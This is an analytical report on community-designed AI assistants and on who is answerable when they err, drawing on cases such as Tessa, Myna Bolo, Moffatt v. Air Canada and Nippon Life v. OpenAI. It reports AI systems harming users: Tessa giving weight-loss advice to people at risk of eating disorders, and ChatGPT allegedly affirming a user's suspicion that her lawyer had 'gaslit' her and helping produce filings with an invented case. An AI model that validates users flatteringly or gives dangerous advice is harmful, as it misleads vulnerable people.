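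Between May 2023 and October 2024, Planned Parenthood added 15 replies on transgender health and others on miscarriage, sexual assault and the safe use of sex toys. It reworded replies that assumed a user's gender, added more statistics and links, and made it clearer that Roo is an AI. It also added more ways to ask for a human, which partly addresses a problem the study had created, since the researchers had removed the link to a live educator from the version the teenagers tried. Planned Parenthood left a topic menu, a dark mode and a more advanced language model for later.

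Liem and colleagues don't report any test of the revised Roo. It probably fits LGBTQ+ teenagers better, because it now answers questions it used to miss. But nobody measured how many more it answers, or whether teenagers felt less ashamed or learned more. The researchers also analyzed only what the teenagers posted about Roo, not their conversations with it. Roo is part of a randomized trial of an HIV-prevention texting programme, but that trial tests the whole programme, so it can't isolate the effect of the teenagers' suggestions.

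### Advice that assumes a different life

Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey employs people who have lived with mental illness or addiction to help others in the same position. It was interested in an AI system that would recommend services and benefits. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) discussed the idea with 16 of these peer specialists and 10 of the people they help ("service users"). Half of the service users had never used generative AI outside peer support sessions, and none had used it during one. The researchers therefore showed participants sets of comic strips about what the system could do, what data it would need and how it would learn from feedback. After each set, participants discussed benefits, risks and possible safeguards.

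The peer specialists' worries cover most of the table above. They avoid clinical words like "patient" and "compliance" because these imply that one person is in charge of the other. Advice to join a gym is useless to someone who can't afford one, and so is advice to sleep eight hours for someone who doesn't know where they will sleep tonight. One peer specialist expected the AI to suggest services a town or two away that people couldn't reach by bus.

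The discussion of disclosure was the most useful for anyone building a high-stakes assistant. Eligibility for help can depend on income, criminal records and other details people have good reason to hide. If someone leaves out a conviction, the AI may accept their account and confidently recommend a programme that will reject them, but disclosing it gives the organization a record that could hurt them. Participants suggested asking for ranges instead of exact figures, replacing names with initials or numbers, and letting people choose whether the system remembers them. One service user would accept short-term storage but thought more than a year was too long.

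A tenants' group could go further and design its assistant not to ask about immigration status. The assistant can explain how a benefit works for citizens, green-card holders and people without papers, and readers can find the part that applies to them.

These participants were reacting to comic strips, so the failures they described were mostly predictions. Their comments are still a good source of test cases, because a developer could check in an afternoon whether a current model recommends the gym.

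### Questions in people's own words

Some young Nigerians living with HIV call the virus "H" and their medicine "sweet". A developer in Switzerland would be unlikely to guess that "sweet" means medicine. *Domain-specific Embeddings for Question-Answering Systems* (Martin, Pande and colleagues, 2024) describes a question-and-answer chatbot that can use such words because its future users helped supply its content.

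The project recruited 23 "champions" to represent those users, and they influenced what the chatbot covers by writing down what they wanted to know about HIV. Counsellors added the questions their clients usually ask. ChatGPT supplied further questions and some draft answers, which Nigerian health experts revised. The experts decided what the final answers say. The resulting set has more than 400 questions with answers on 15 topics, in English and Nigerian Pidgin.

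When a user asks a question, the software finds the most similar stored questions, and the user confirms which one they meant. The software then returns the experts' answer word for word, so no language model can distort it.

In laboratory tests, the chosen search model found the right answer for 85.7% of new English questions written by GPT-3.5 and 91.8% of the same questions in Pidgin. When the champions typed in 126 questions of their own, they judged that the chatbot had understood 75% and were fully satisfied with 68% of the replies. The two tests measured different things, but the lower scores on the champions' questions are a reason to doubt any language test that relies on invented questions.

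Five people accounted for nearly half of the misunderstandings. The researchers suspect that these people asked ambiguous questions or ones the chatbot didn't cover. The five may instead write differently from other users, in which case the 75% average would hide a group that the chatbot serves badly. A tenants' group should therefore look at results for each language and kind of user, as well as the average.

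The evaluation's two larger weaknesses are that the champions tested a tool they had helped to make, and that it was not compared with a version made without them. Single words like "sweet" are also relatively easy for a chatbot to handle. *Between Myths and Metaphors* (2025) notes that people often describe sexual health problems indirectly, and that chatbots which manage a simple exchange often fail when the language becomes more local.

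### How members can change a bot themselves

The teenagers who reviewed Roo had to wait for Planned Parenthood to act. Botender, a system that Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026), in *Botender*, built for Discord, lets members of a community change a bot's instructions without writing code:

1. A member proposes a task in plain language. It has a trigger, which defines when the bot should act, and an action, which defines what it should do.
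2. Botender uses a language model to invent messages that might expose a weakness in the instructions, and shows how the bot would reply to each.
3. Members mark the replies as good or bad, discuss the ones they disagree about, and edit the instructions. After every edit, Botender runs the saved cases again, in case a fix for one has spoiled another.
4. Once three members have voted for the change, they can put it into use. A community can raise or lower that number.

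The invented messages are meant to reveal three faults: ambiguous phrases, wording that is too narrow, and side effects on the community. Suppose a tenants' group writes "When someone mentions an eviction notice, tell them to respond to the court at once." A message from a tenant with a three-day notice would show that "eviction notice" is ambiguous, since there is no court case yet. One about a landlord who texts "be out by Friday" would show that the trigger is too narrow. A third might involve a side effect, with a tenant so frightened of courts that the urgent tone makes them move out.

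To test whether Botender's cases help, the researchers showed each of 90 people one of nine sets of bot instructions, along with five of Botender's cases and five ordinary test cases. Most thought Botender's cases revealed more ways to improve the bot. Rated individually on this, Botender's cases averaged 4.1 and the ordinary ones averaged 3.5.

The researchers then gave Botender to 31 people on six Discord servers for five days. The participants put 69 tasks into use and saved 800 cases, 95% of which Botender had generated. They made 59% of their edits in response to a specific case and 37% in response to general issues. They rated the bots 6.1 out of 7 for how well they reflected their community, and 30 of the 31 wanted to keep using Botender.

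This is encouraging evidence about the method, but it comes from communities where little was at stake, such as groups of friends, a research lab and a country band's fans. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, so the amount of activity is weak evidence of what volunteers would do. The people who rated the bots had also designed them, and on the largest server they made up 6 of the 429 members.

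A tenants' group that used Botender could let members vote on wording and require a lawyer's approval for any reply that states a date or a right. The group would also need a more capable version of the software, because the one in the study handles one message at a time. Its bot could ask which paper a tenant is holding but couldn't use the answer.

### When local norms and medical advice conflict

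The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health organization in Mumbai, runs Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community and can pass their questions to human experts. Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025) studied the development of a reproductive health chatbot with the foundation in *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* The title, which mixes Hindi and English, means roughly "Does family planning happen after marriage?"

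*OpenBloom* (2026) describes what is probably the same chatbot. Despite extensive work on its instructions, the chatbot gave contraception advice that treated the choice as the woman's alone and ignored the family's part in it.

Whether that is a fault depends on who is asking. A woman who will make the decision with her husband and mother-in-law may find such advice useless. Another may be asking a chatbot because she doesn't want her family to know, and advice to talk it over at home could put her at risk. If older relatives sat on the chatbot's design panel, they might well prefer the family-centred answer. It would be safer for the chatbot to describe every method, then ask whether she wants to decide alone or with somebody.

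Dey, S and colleagues (2025) provide more examples in *Beyond the Rubric*. They gave Myna Bolo 330 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. Myna Bolo answered 244, and HealthBench's automated grader gave those answers consistently low scores, although local health workers had rated several of them highly. Two Hindi-speaking reviewers then read the answers to find out why.

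The grading criteria were often written for another country. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo named rohu and katla, which are common in India, and lost marks for leaving out a list of fish sold in the United States. It gave the price of a contraceptive coil in rupees and explained that government hospitals fit it free, but the criteria required information about US insurance and prices in dollars. In these cases the local answer is plainly better for a woman in Mumbai.

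Two other answers are harder to defend. In one, a user whose period was almost two weeks late asked whether to worry. Myna Bolo suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance". Under HealthBench, it should have explicitly recommended a test if she was sexually active. Dey and colleagues consider the two equivalent, and think the softer wording respects women in a place where sex before marriage is taboo. But they are equivalent only for a reader who knows what can cause pregnancy. "Sex even once can lead to pregnancy, and a test can tell you" would give her that information and be just as discreet, because it doesn't ask her to admit anything.

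The other user had given birth two weeks earlier and was crying every day. She asked for medicine, perhaps herbal, or a home remedy. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a doctor. HealthBench's criteria called for the names of antidepressants, which Dey and colleagues reasonably think a chatbot shouldn't suggest. But tea and meditation are still not a sufficient answer. In any culture, someone needs to ask her soon whether she has thought of harming herself or the baby.

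The researchers were also judging their own project. Both reviewers were co-authors, and some of the other authors work for the foundation. The paper also doesn't give the share of low scores that were unfair.

A sample conversation in MIT Solve's *Myna Bolo ('Speak' in Hindi)* shows why a good cultural fit can't replace medical checking. A woman has heard that pain in the uterus leads to infection, that an injection then causes tuberculosis, and that this prevents pregnancy. The chatbot replies kindly, in her own mix of Hindi and English, that this isn't entirely right and that tuberculosis is no direct reason for failing to conceive. But tuberculosis can infect the fallopian tubes and is a well-known cause of infertility in India. A woman who received that reply would have little reason to doubt it, though the sample may not reflect how Myna Bolo answers today.

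Some cultural conflicts are about how advice is given. *Socheton* (2025) describes focus groups in which women were disappointed when a health worker recommended menstrual cups in place of homemade cloth pads. They accepted that cups are good products, but only if the family understands and agrees. One feared that a girl who used a cup in secret could become unmarriageable. Cloth can be safe if it is washed well and dried completely, so an assistant could explain how to do that and mention cups as another option.

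These examples suggest a way to divide the decisions. Clinicians should decide which facts, options and danger signs an answer must contain. Community members should choose the words, the order and the examples. The person asking should decide whether anyone else becomes involved. Members will sometimes want to remove a fact, such as how an unmarried woman can get contraception. The organization should keep it even if most members disagree, because the woman who needs it would bear the consequences of not knowing.

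### Criticisms of participation

Groups of 15 or 23 people are too small to represent a community. Nine of the 15 teenagers in the Roo study were white, and all had volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in sexual health. How much this matters depends on what the group is for. If a problem affects a share $p$ of users, the chance that a random group of $n$ people includes at least one of them is

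$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A group of 15 people has a 79% chance of including someone affected by a problem that one user in ten has, but only a 26% chance if the problem affects one in fifty. A small group can find many of the common problems if people speak up, but it will miss most of the rare ones and can't show how common any of them is. Peng and colleagues reply that they kept recruiting until new sessions stopped producing new themes. This rule is sensible for collecting ideas, but it can't reveal the concerns of people who never attended.

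The work can also be poorly paid or unpaid. The teenagers received $30 a month in gift cards for active participation in all of their council's projects, and the New Jersey participants received $60 for a session of about an hour. Martin and colleagues don't mention paying the champions. A community organization can reduce the burden on members by learning from questions people already send, and by paying members for the judgments only they can make.

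A more serious complaint is that organizations consult people without giving them power. Liem and colleagues call the teenagers co-designers, but Planned Parenthood kept authority over Roo's content. It chose changes according to how often the teenagers raised them, how much support they had and how easily it could make them. Delgado and colleagues' review of AI projects found that this arrangement is usual. Planned Parenthood must be able to reject suggestions that are medically wrong, but that doesn't explain why it should also make the final decision on a topic menu. At the least, an organization could publish each request it rejects and its reason.

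The people who take part may not speak for the rest of their community. The service users in New Jersey joined through the peer specialists' networks, so people who had fallen out with the staff were probably missing. But the researchers held separate workshops for service users, who could then criticise the idea without staff listening. Botender's voting rule also offers some protection, but an administrator can set the threshold to one vote and keep editing rights to themselves. One participant, who had more administrative rights than other members, wanted to delete tasks without a vote and was the only person who didn't want to keep using the system. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that software can hardly overcome the power relations within a community.

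### Whether a well-written prompt would do as well

If a few sentences of context gave a general-purpose assistant the same cultural fit, a community would have less reason to build its own. Two peer specialists from the New Jersey workshops reported mixed results with AI. One found an AI's examples unsuitable for people in supportive housing. After the specialist told it that the residents would be cynical, burnt out and slow to trust, its replies suited them better. The other specialist received two wrong web addresses for a housing authority, a street address that didn't seem to exist and a phone number that no longer worked.

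These cases don't amount to a comparison, but prompting seems to have improved the tone in the first, and the second needed better facts, which web search might supply. The Indian chatbot's trouble with family decisions suggests that instructions don't always fix deeper assumptions, although newer models may follow instructions better.

The first story also makes the distinction between the two kinds of assistant less clear. The prompt worked because its writer knew the residents. A frightened tenant is unlikely to write such a prompt, so someone in the community would have to write it for them, which is a modest form of community design.

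Like the accuracy trial for the legal aid office, a fair test would put the same questions to several versions of one base model:

| Version | What the model receives besides the question |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| User's context | One sentence about the person's situation |
| Outsider's instructions | A prompt by a skilled writer who has read about the community but consulted nobody in it |
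| Members' instructions | A prompt that community members wrote and tested |
| Full narrow assistant | The members' prompt and a curated corpus |

Comparing the version that uses the outsider's instructions with the one that uses the members' would show what participation adds. Community members who had no part in the design should score each of the five parts of cultural fit separately, without knowing which version they are reading. Clinicians or lawyers should check the facts.

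In *Designing with Culture*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain isolated cultural factors by showing 61 health workers in rural India four chatbots with identical health content. One was neutral, and the other three appealed to social norms in different ways.

Besides ratings, the test should record who comes back after a few months and who gets help, because *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* notes that people often try a health chatbot eagerly and then stop using it. Work on Myna Bolo is moving in that direction. Stanford University's *Evidence for AI-Enabled Women's Health Care* describes experiments on whether voice messages, privacy or a link to a health worker lead more people to seek care. The Gates Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of an AI-Powered Chatbot for Heavy Menstrual Bleeding* announces a randomized trial with 400 women in Mumbai. Adding a version with instructions written by an outsider would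 take little extra work in experiments like these, since the researchers already have the users and the measurements.

If the outsider's version did just as well, a tenants' group could spare its members many evenings of testing prompts. The group would still have to ask members which personal details the assistant may request and how long it may keep them, because a leak would put those members in danger.

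## Who is answerable when an assistant is wrong

A tenant who misses a court deadline because of a chatbot's answer may want an explanation, a correction, compensation, or the chatbot shut down. The person who can meet one of these demands often can't meet the others.

| Question | General-purpose assistant | Community tool on a company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain the error? | The company, which has the logs and the model, though a single user may struggle to get a reply | The organization, which may need its contractor's logs and can't see inside the model |
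| Who can correct it? | The company, for every user at once | The organization, if the fault is in the documents or instructions; otherwise the contractor or the model supplier |
| Who compensates the person harmed? | The company, if a court finds it liable | Probably the organization first; whether it can recover the money from a supplier depends on their contract |
| Who can shut it down? | The company, or a court | The organization, or a supplier that withdraws its service |

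Unlike a company that runs its own assistant, a community organization usually depends on a contractor and a model supplier, and each of the three can blame another when the assistant is wrong. This happened with Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot that gave some users dieting tips.

### Tessa

Researchers at several universities, including Washington University in St. Louis and Stanford, built the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders in at-risk women. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, funded the work. Cass, a chatbot company then called X2AI, supplied and ran the software. The researchers wrote Tessa's replies in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, says in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) that Tessa by design "couldn't go off the rails".

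*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never purely rule-based, because an algorithm judged the tone of each message. But the algorithm only helped choose among prewritten replies. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), the scripted version did well in a clinical trial, and NEDA began offering it to website visitors in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added generative AI, so Tessa could compose new answers.

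NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA knew about the upgrade. Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, says the contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says that nobody told NEDA and that it would have refused.

One warning came in October 2022, when NEDA forwarded screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organization, in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Somebody quickly removed the wording, but nobody has established who wrote it. Rauws says it was part of the script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. Rauws also says that NEDA itself reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023. Thompson doesn't know which incident Rauws means.

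The harm became public because of NEDA's separate decision to close its human helpline. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. News of the closure led people to try Tessa, including Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed.

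NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's account in a statement it later deleted, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. It took down its chatbot, Tessa, on May 30, 2023, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots. Thompson says in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* that NEDA "hadn't seen anything like that" among 5,289 users of a "closed product". That is hard to reconcile with the October complaint, unless Thompson meant only the advice on calories.

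Putting NEDA's trusted name on Tessa didn't give NEDA control over what the chatbot said, whichever side is right about the contract. The name attracted users and gave Ostroff and Maxwell somewhere to complain, and NEDA could switch the chatbot off within a day. But either the contract allowed the upgrade, in which case NEDA had signed that control away, or Cass broke the contract and NEDA failed to notice for months. NEDA paid nothing for the service, which can't have made it easier to insist on approving changes.

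Curated sources didn't prevent the harm either. Rauws says Cass restricted the generative feature to authoritative material and attached disclaimers. Advice to lose a pound or two a week is standard for the general public, so an authoritative source could easily contain it. The researchers who had written Tessa's original replies understood why that advice was dangerous for its users, but Cass's upgrade bypassed them.

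### When a wrong answer leads to liability

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, has made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out such refunds after travel. Air Canada had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" but had refused to refund the difference.

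In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
3. Air Canada had been careless in making it.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because a chatbot is part of the airline's website like any other page. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. (The damages should apparently have been C$20 higher, since the tribunal made two C$10 mistakes in adding up the fares.)

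People's Law School runs Beagle+ in the same province, so the decision is relevant to it. A link to the correct page may not excuse a wrong answer. But the tribunal based Air Canada's duty of care on a commercial relationship, and someone who asks a charity's free chatbot a question isn't a customer in that sense. Small-claims decisions also don't bind other courts, and Air Canada's defence was weak because it relied on contract terms that it never produced. A tenant's loss would be harder to prove than the extra cost of a ticket, because the tenant would have to show that responding to the court on time would have made a difference.

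A German court has gone further against a general-purpose system. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I issued an interim injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, after they falsely linked two publishers to scams. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law makes an ordinary search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly liable because the overviews made claims that did not appear in any of the pages they cited. Like the Canadian tribunal, it rejected the argument that users should have checked.

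Google plans to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider the issue in a similar case from Hamm. The Munich injunction protects businesses that the AI described falsely, so a person who followed bad advice would need a different claim. Vetrugno thinks the principle covers any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. If so, it could also cover a German tenants' association. The association chose to offer the model's answers to the public, though it could try to argue that it doesn't control the model.

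In the United States, both users and third parties are suing OpenAI over bad answers. In one suit, filed in a California state court, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

The other suit was brought in a federal court in Illinois by a user's opponent, the insurer Nippon Life. *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) alleges that after Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. According to the complaint, she showed the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT allegedly said yes, and she fired her lawyers and used it to produce more than 60 filings, one of which cited an invented case. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal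 process and practising law without a license.

Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes a tension in OpenAI's defence. OpenAI says ChatGPT "advances access to justice", but also that the chatbot predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly could see the chats. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. If Nippon Life wins, the money will go to Nippon Life, the insurer, and not to Dela Torre, who by this account received the bad advice.

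### Giving legal advice without a license

Nippon Life's licensing claim also matters to community organizations. US states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers, and each state defines that practice differently. The rules usually distinguish legal information, which anyone may give, from legal advice. Pham and Garcia (2025), in *AI for Good*, cite a definition under which information is general and applies to everybody, while advice applies the law to one person's facts or recommends what that person should do. In their view, an immigration app may explain what to do if immigration officers come to the door, but should not tell someone the best way to win their own asylum case.

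A housing assistant gives more accurate answers if it asks which paper the tenant has and when it arrived, but if it then calculates the tenant's deadline, it is applying the law to one person's facts. A cautious organization could instead have the assistant explain the rules for a three-day notice and a Summons, with an example of how to count the days, and let the tenant decide which rule applies. That is legally safer, but some tenants will choose the wrong rule.

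Being free and local doesn't exempt an organization from rules on who may give legal advice. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train people who aren't lawyers, including a South Bronx pastor, to help New Yorkers fill in a one-page answer to debt-collection lawsuits. In 2022 a federal judge blocked New York from enforcing those rules against Upsolve, but a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, threw out that order in September 2025. Law360's *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching* explains that the court considered the rules neutral about the content of speech, which makes them easier for the state to defend.

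In March 2026 a new judge dismissed the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026). Upsolve has appealed. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief* supports Upsolve and argues that New York should have to produce evidence that the advice harms anyone. The case is about human volunteers, but a New York group that replaced the pastor with a chatbot could hardly count on better treatment.

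Colorado has taken the opposite approach. In September 2025, the state office that regulates lawyers adopted a policy of giving low priority to prosecuting developers of legal-help tools, according to EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026). The policy helps small organizations that can't afford a test case, but it covers only that office's prosecutions, so an injured user can presumably still sue.

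The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would assign responsibility more explicitly. As amended in May 2026, the bill would forbid anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot from knowingly letting it impersonate a lawyer, doctor or other licensed professional. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not remove liability. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

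The bill exempts developers that license their chatbot technology to someone else. OpenAI would therefore be responsible for ChatGPT, but a tenants' group that built an assistant on OpenAI's model would be responsible for that assistant. NEDA would have been an operator of Tessa because it deployed the chatbot. Cass could have been one too because it ran the software, though it might have claimed the exemption.

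An earlier version went further, covering "substantive" advice, according to Yolin's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (2026), and letting harmed users sue for damages, according to Dechert (2026). The amended text gives users no right to sue, although its title still mentions damages. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows the bill in the Senate Rules Committee since June 5, 2026, so it isn't law.

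### Who can see what users type

An organization needs records to explain an error, but those records can also expose its users. Cass faced this conflict over Tessa. Rauws declined to describe the incident in early 2023 because it involved a user's question and Cass's privacy policy required that person's consent.

Several parties may hold part of a conversation with a tenants' group's assistant:

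| Who | What they may hold | How the group can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The tenants' group | Messages, phone numbers, times and retrieved passages | Don't ask for immigration status; delete logs on a fixed schedule |
| Its contractor | Copies of the same logs, and backups | Require deletion of both in the contract |
| The model supplier | The text of each question, with the instructions and passages | Remove names before sending it; pay for terms under which the supplier keeps nothing |
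| The messaging service | The fact that a certain phone contacted the group | Offer a web page that needs no account |

The last row describes a particular weakness of narrow assistants. A record that somebody contacted an HIV clinic's chatbot may reveal something sensitive about them even if nobody reads the chat, whereas a record that they opened ChatGPT reveals almost nothing without the chat itself.

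The danger also depends on the secret, and for immigration status the main fear is the government. Pham and Garcia warn that data brokers sell personal information that immigration enforcement then uses. They recommend storing names and addresses in a separate encrypted file, so that a thief who opens one file can't tell whose story it contains. That works less well for free text, because someone who describes their street, job and children may be easy to identify without a name. The alternatives to an app carry risks too. Attending a legal workshop at a church or school has become more dangerous since the Trump administration ended the policy of generally avoiding immigration enforcement in those places.

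Someone who asks an assistant about HIV status or an unwanted pregnancy may have reason to fear a neighbour finding out. A volunteer who reads the logs at a small clinic may recognise the woman who wrote in, even without her name, while a stranger at OpenAI almost certainly won't. Some people may therefore reasonably prefer a distant company, so an organization should let as few local people as possible read identifiable messages.

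Pregnancy can also create legal risk in US states that ban abortion, where a prosecutor might want a message about a missed period or abortion pills. A US court can generally order an organization to hand over records even if it promised to keep them private, and the IRC's policy for ALMA allows for this. Conversations with a lawyer usually have strong legal protection, but that protection probably doesn't cover an assistant that avoids legal advice so as not to act as a lawyer.

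Courts can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a federal judge in a New York copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero-data-retention agreements. A small organization can get similar protection only if its supplier offers such terms. Because information is safest when neither the organization nor its supplier has it, the assistant shouldn't ask for a fact that would be dangerous if disclosed unless the answer depends on it.

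### A close organization or a rich one

NEDA acted within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Google left the false claims about the publishers uncorrected after receiving their formal legal demand, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). The publishers could afford to go to court, but few tenants could. These are only two cases, and an operator close to its users can still be slow to act. New York City kept its MyCity chatbot online for nearly two years after reporters exposed its errors.

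NEDA took Tessa down but needed Cass to explain what had gone wrong, and Cass disagreed with the researchers even about who had written the snack advice. A tenants' group with no technical staff would be in the same position. OpenAI has engineers who can trace a fault and enough money to pay a large judgment. The group might have less money than one evicted family has lost, and compensating that family could close the group and leave its other members without help. Insurance may help if it covers automated answers, which the group should check before launch.

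People may also hesitate to complain about an organization they depend on. A refugee whose caseworker arranges their rent has a reason not to accuse the caseworker's organization of giving bad advice. Letting people complain through another body, such as a law school clinic, would help.

NEDA could switch Tessa off, which met Civic AI's requirement that communities be able to shut their systems down. But NEDA closed its helpline the same month it shut Tessa down, so its users lost both. An organization will hesitate less to shut down a faulty assistant if users can get help elsewhere.

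### Remedies, and whether any have worked

The best evidence for a remedy comes from Tessa's early days. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that seven researchers read the transcripts of 2,409 users every month for six months and found replies that could do harm. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team replaced much of the automatic praise with neutral wording. After March 10, 2020, once many changes were in place, they read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors.

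The researchers judged their own corrections without a fixed standard, so this is modest evidence, but they needed at most 60 hours to read more than 150,000 messages, or under a second and a half per message. They could read that fast partly because their own team had written Tessa's replies. With a generative assistant, someone has to check the replies too. At ten seconds each, checking 105,000 replies, as many as Tessa sent, would take about 290 hours, so a small organization would have to read a sample.

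A supplier contract might have prevented the dispute between NEDA and Cass. For a tenants' group, it should say that:

- the contractor may not change the model, or how the assistant produces answers, without written consent;
- the group can see the logs and switch the assistant off without asking anyone;
- the contractor must help investigate a complaint within a set number of days;
- a named party pays if the contractor's change causes harm.

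The group should also read its model supplier's rules. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* quotes OpenAI's rules as restricting legal and medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A group that ignored this restriction would have a weak case for asking OpenAI to share the cost of a mistake.

A contract works only if someone checks that the supplier follows it. NEDA could have done this cheaply with a weekly test. The original Tessa could send only approved sentences, so a test that flagged any other sentence would probably have revealed the upgrade soon after. A generative assistant's wording varies from one answer to the next, so its test would have to compare facts, such as the number of days in a deadline.

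One named person should be responsible for that test and for every complaint. After Ostroff complained, somebody deleted the snack advice but apparently didn't find out where it had come from. A person responsible for the complaint would have had to trace the advice, which might have exposed the change to Tessa seven months before Maxwell did. No trial has shown that naming a responsible person reduces errors.

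Public error logs have similarly little evidence behind them. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, has an entry on Tessa that an organization could learn from when choosing a chatbot company. A tenants' group could publish its own log, listing each wrong statement, how long it was live, the cause and the correction, without quoting any user.

A public page won't reach most of the people who received a wrong deadline, so the group would have to keep their phone numbers and message them. A warning about the deadline for a Summons is most useful within about two weeks, so the group could delete the numbers after a month and still warn nearly everyone who has time to act.

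Outside audits find faults, as the New York City Comptroller's did with MyCity, but that one came out two years after the launch. A tenants' group could instead ask a legal aid office in another city to test its assistant every few months and publish the results, including any questions where the two organizations disagree about the law.

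## What upkeep costs and who pays for it

Someone has to pay for outside audits, and for everything else an assistant needs after its launch. For as long as tenants use its housing assistant, a tenants' group would have to:

- watch for changes in laws, court forms, addresses and phone numbers;
- revise the affected pages and translate the revisions;
- rerun its test questions whenever the base model changes;
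- read the conversations that went badly and fix the cause;
- keep the software secure, which includes removing access from volunteers who leave;
- close the assistant properly once it can no longer do the rest.

Closing properly means warning users, sending them somewhere else for help, deleting the chat logs and offering the documents to another organization.

### A monthly budget

Suppose the group has 400 pages, 10% of them change each month, and each change takes 45 minutes to check, write and upload. Revision alone then takes

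$$400\times 0.10\times 0.75=30\text{ hours a month}$$

Checking 300 test answers at 3 minutes each adds 15 hours every time the model changes. The other figures here are also invented.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for changes | 2 hours a week | 9 |
| Revising pages | 40 pages at 45 minutes | 30 |
| Retesting | A new model every three months | 5 |
| Reading conversations | 200 at 3 minutes | 10 |
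| Security and software | | 4 |
| **Total** | | **58** |

That is a little over a third of a full-time job, or $2,320 at $40 an hour. If translating a changed page takes half an hour, each extra language adds 20 hours, so three more languages would roughly double the total.

Two volunteers who each give five hours a week provide about 43 hours a month. The tasks other than revision use 28 of those, which leaves 15 hours, or enough time for 20 changed pages. How large a corpus they can maintain depends on how quickly the subject changes:

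| Pages that change each month | A subject that might change this fast | Pages two volunteers can keep current |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | How to get a landlord to make repairs | 1,000 |
| 10% | Food benefits in one state | 200 |
| 25% | Immigration since 2025 | 80 |

A small group could therefore probably sustain a housing assistant, but should think hard before starting one on immigration. Local phone numbers are quick to correct, but somebody has to call all of them to find out which have changed. Changes also tend to come at the same time. If California's new eviction deadline had affected 60 of the group's pages, the volunteers would have had to spend 45 hours revising them before January 1.

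Beagle+, the legal chatbot in British Columbia, costs less than $200 a month to run, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory. Staff also review its conversations, which takes about 0.4 of a full-time job according to Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a panel discussion. If that figure is right, their time would cost about $2,560 a month at $40 an hour, roughly 13 times as much as the software.

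Neither figure includes keeping the legal content current. People's Law School has staff writers and volunteer lawyers for that, but it would need them for its websites even without a chatbot. An organization that already keeps a good website up to date can add an assistant quite cheaply, while one that has to build a corpus from scratch also takes on the 30 hours of revision.

### Reading conversations and retesting

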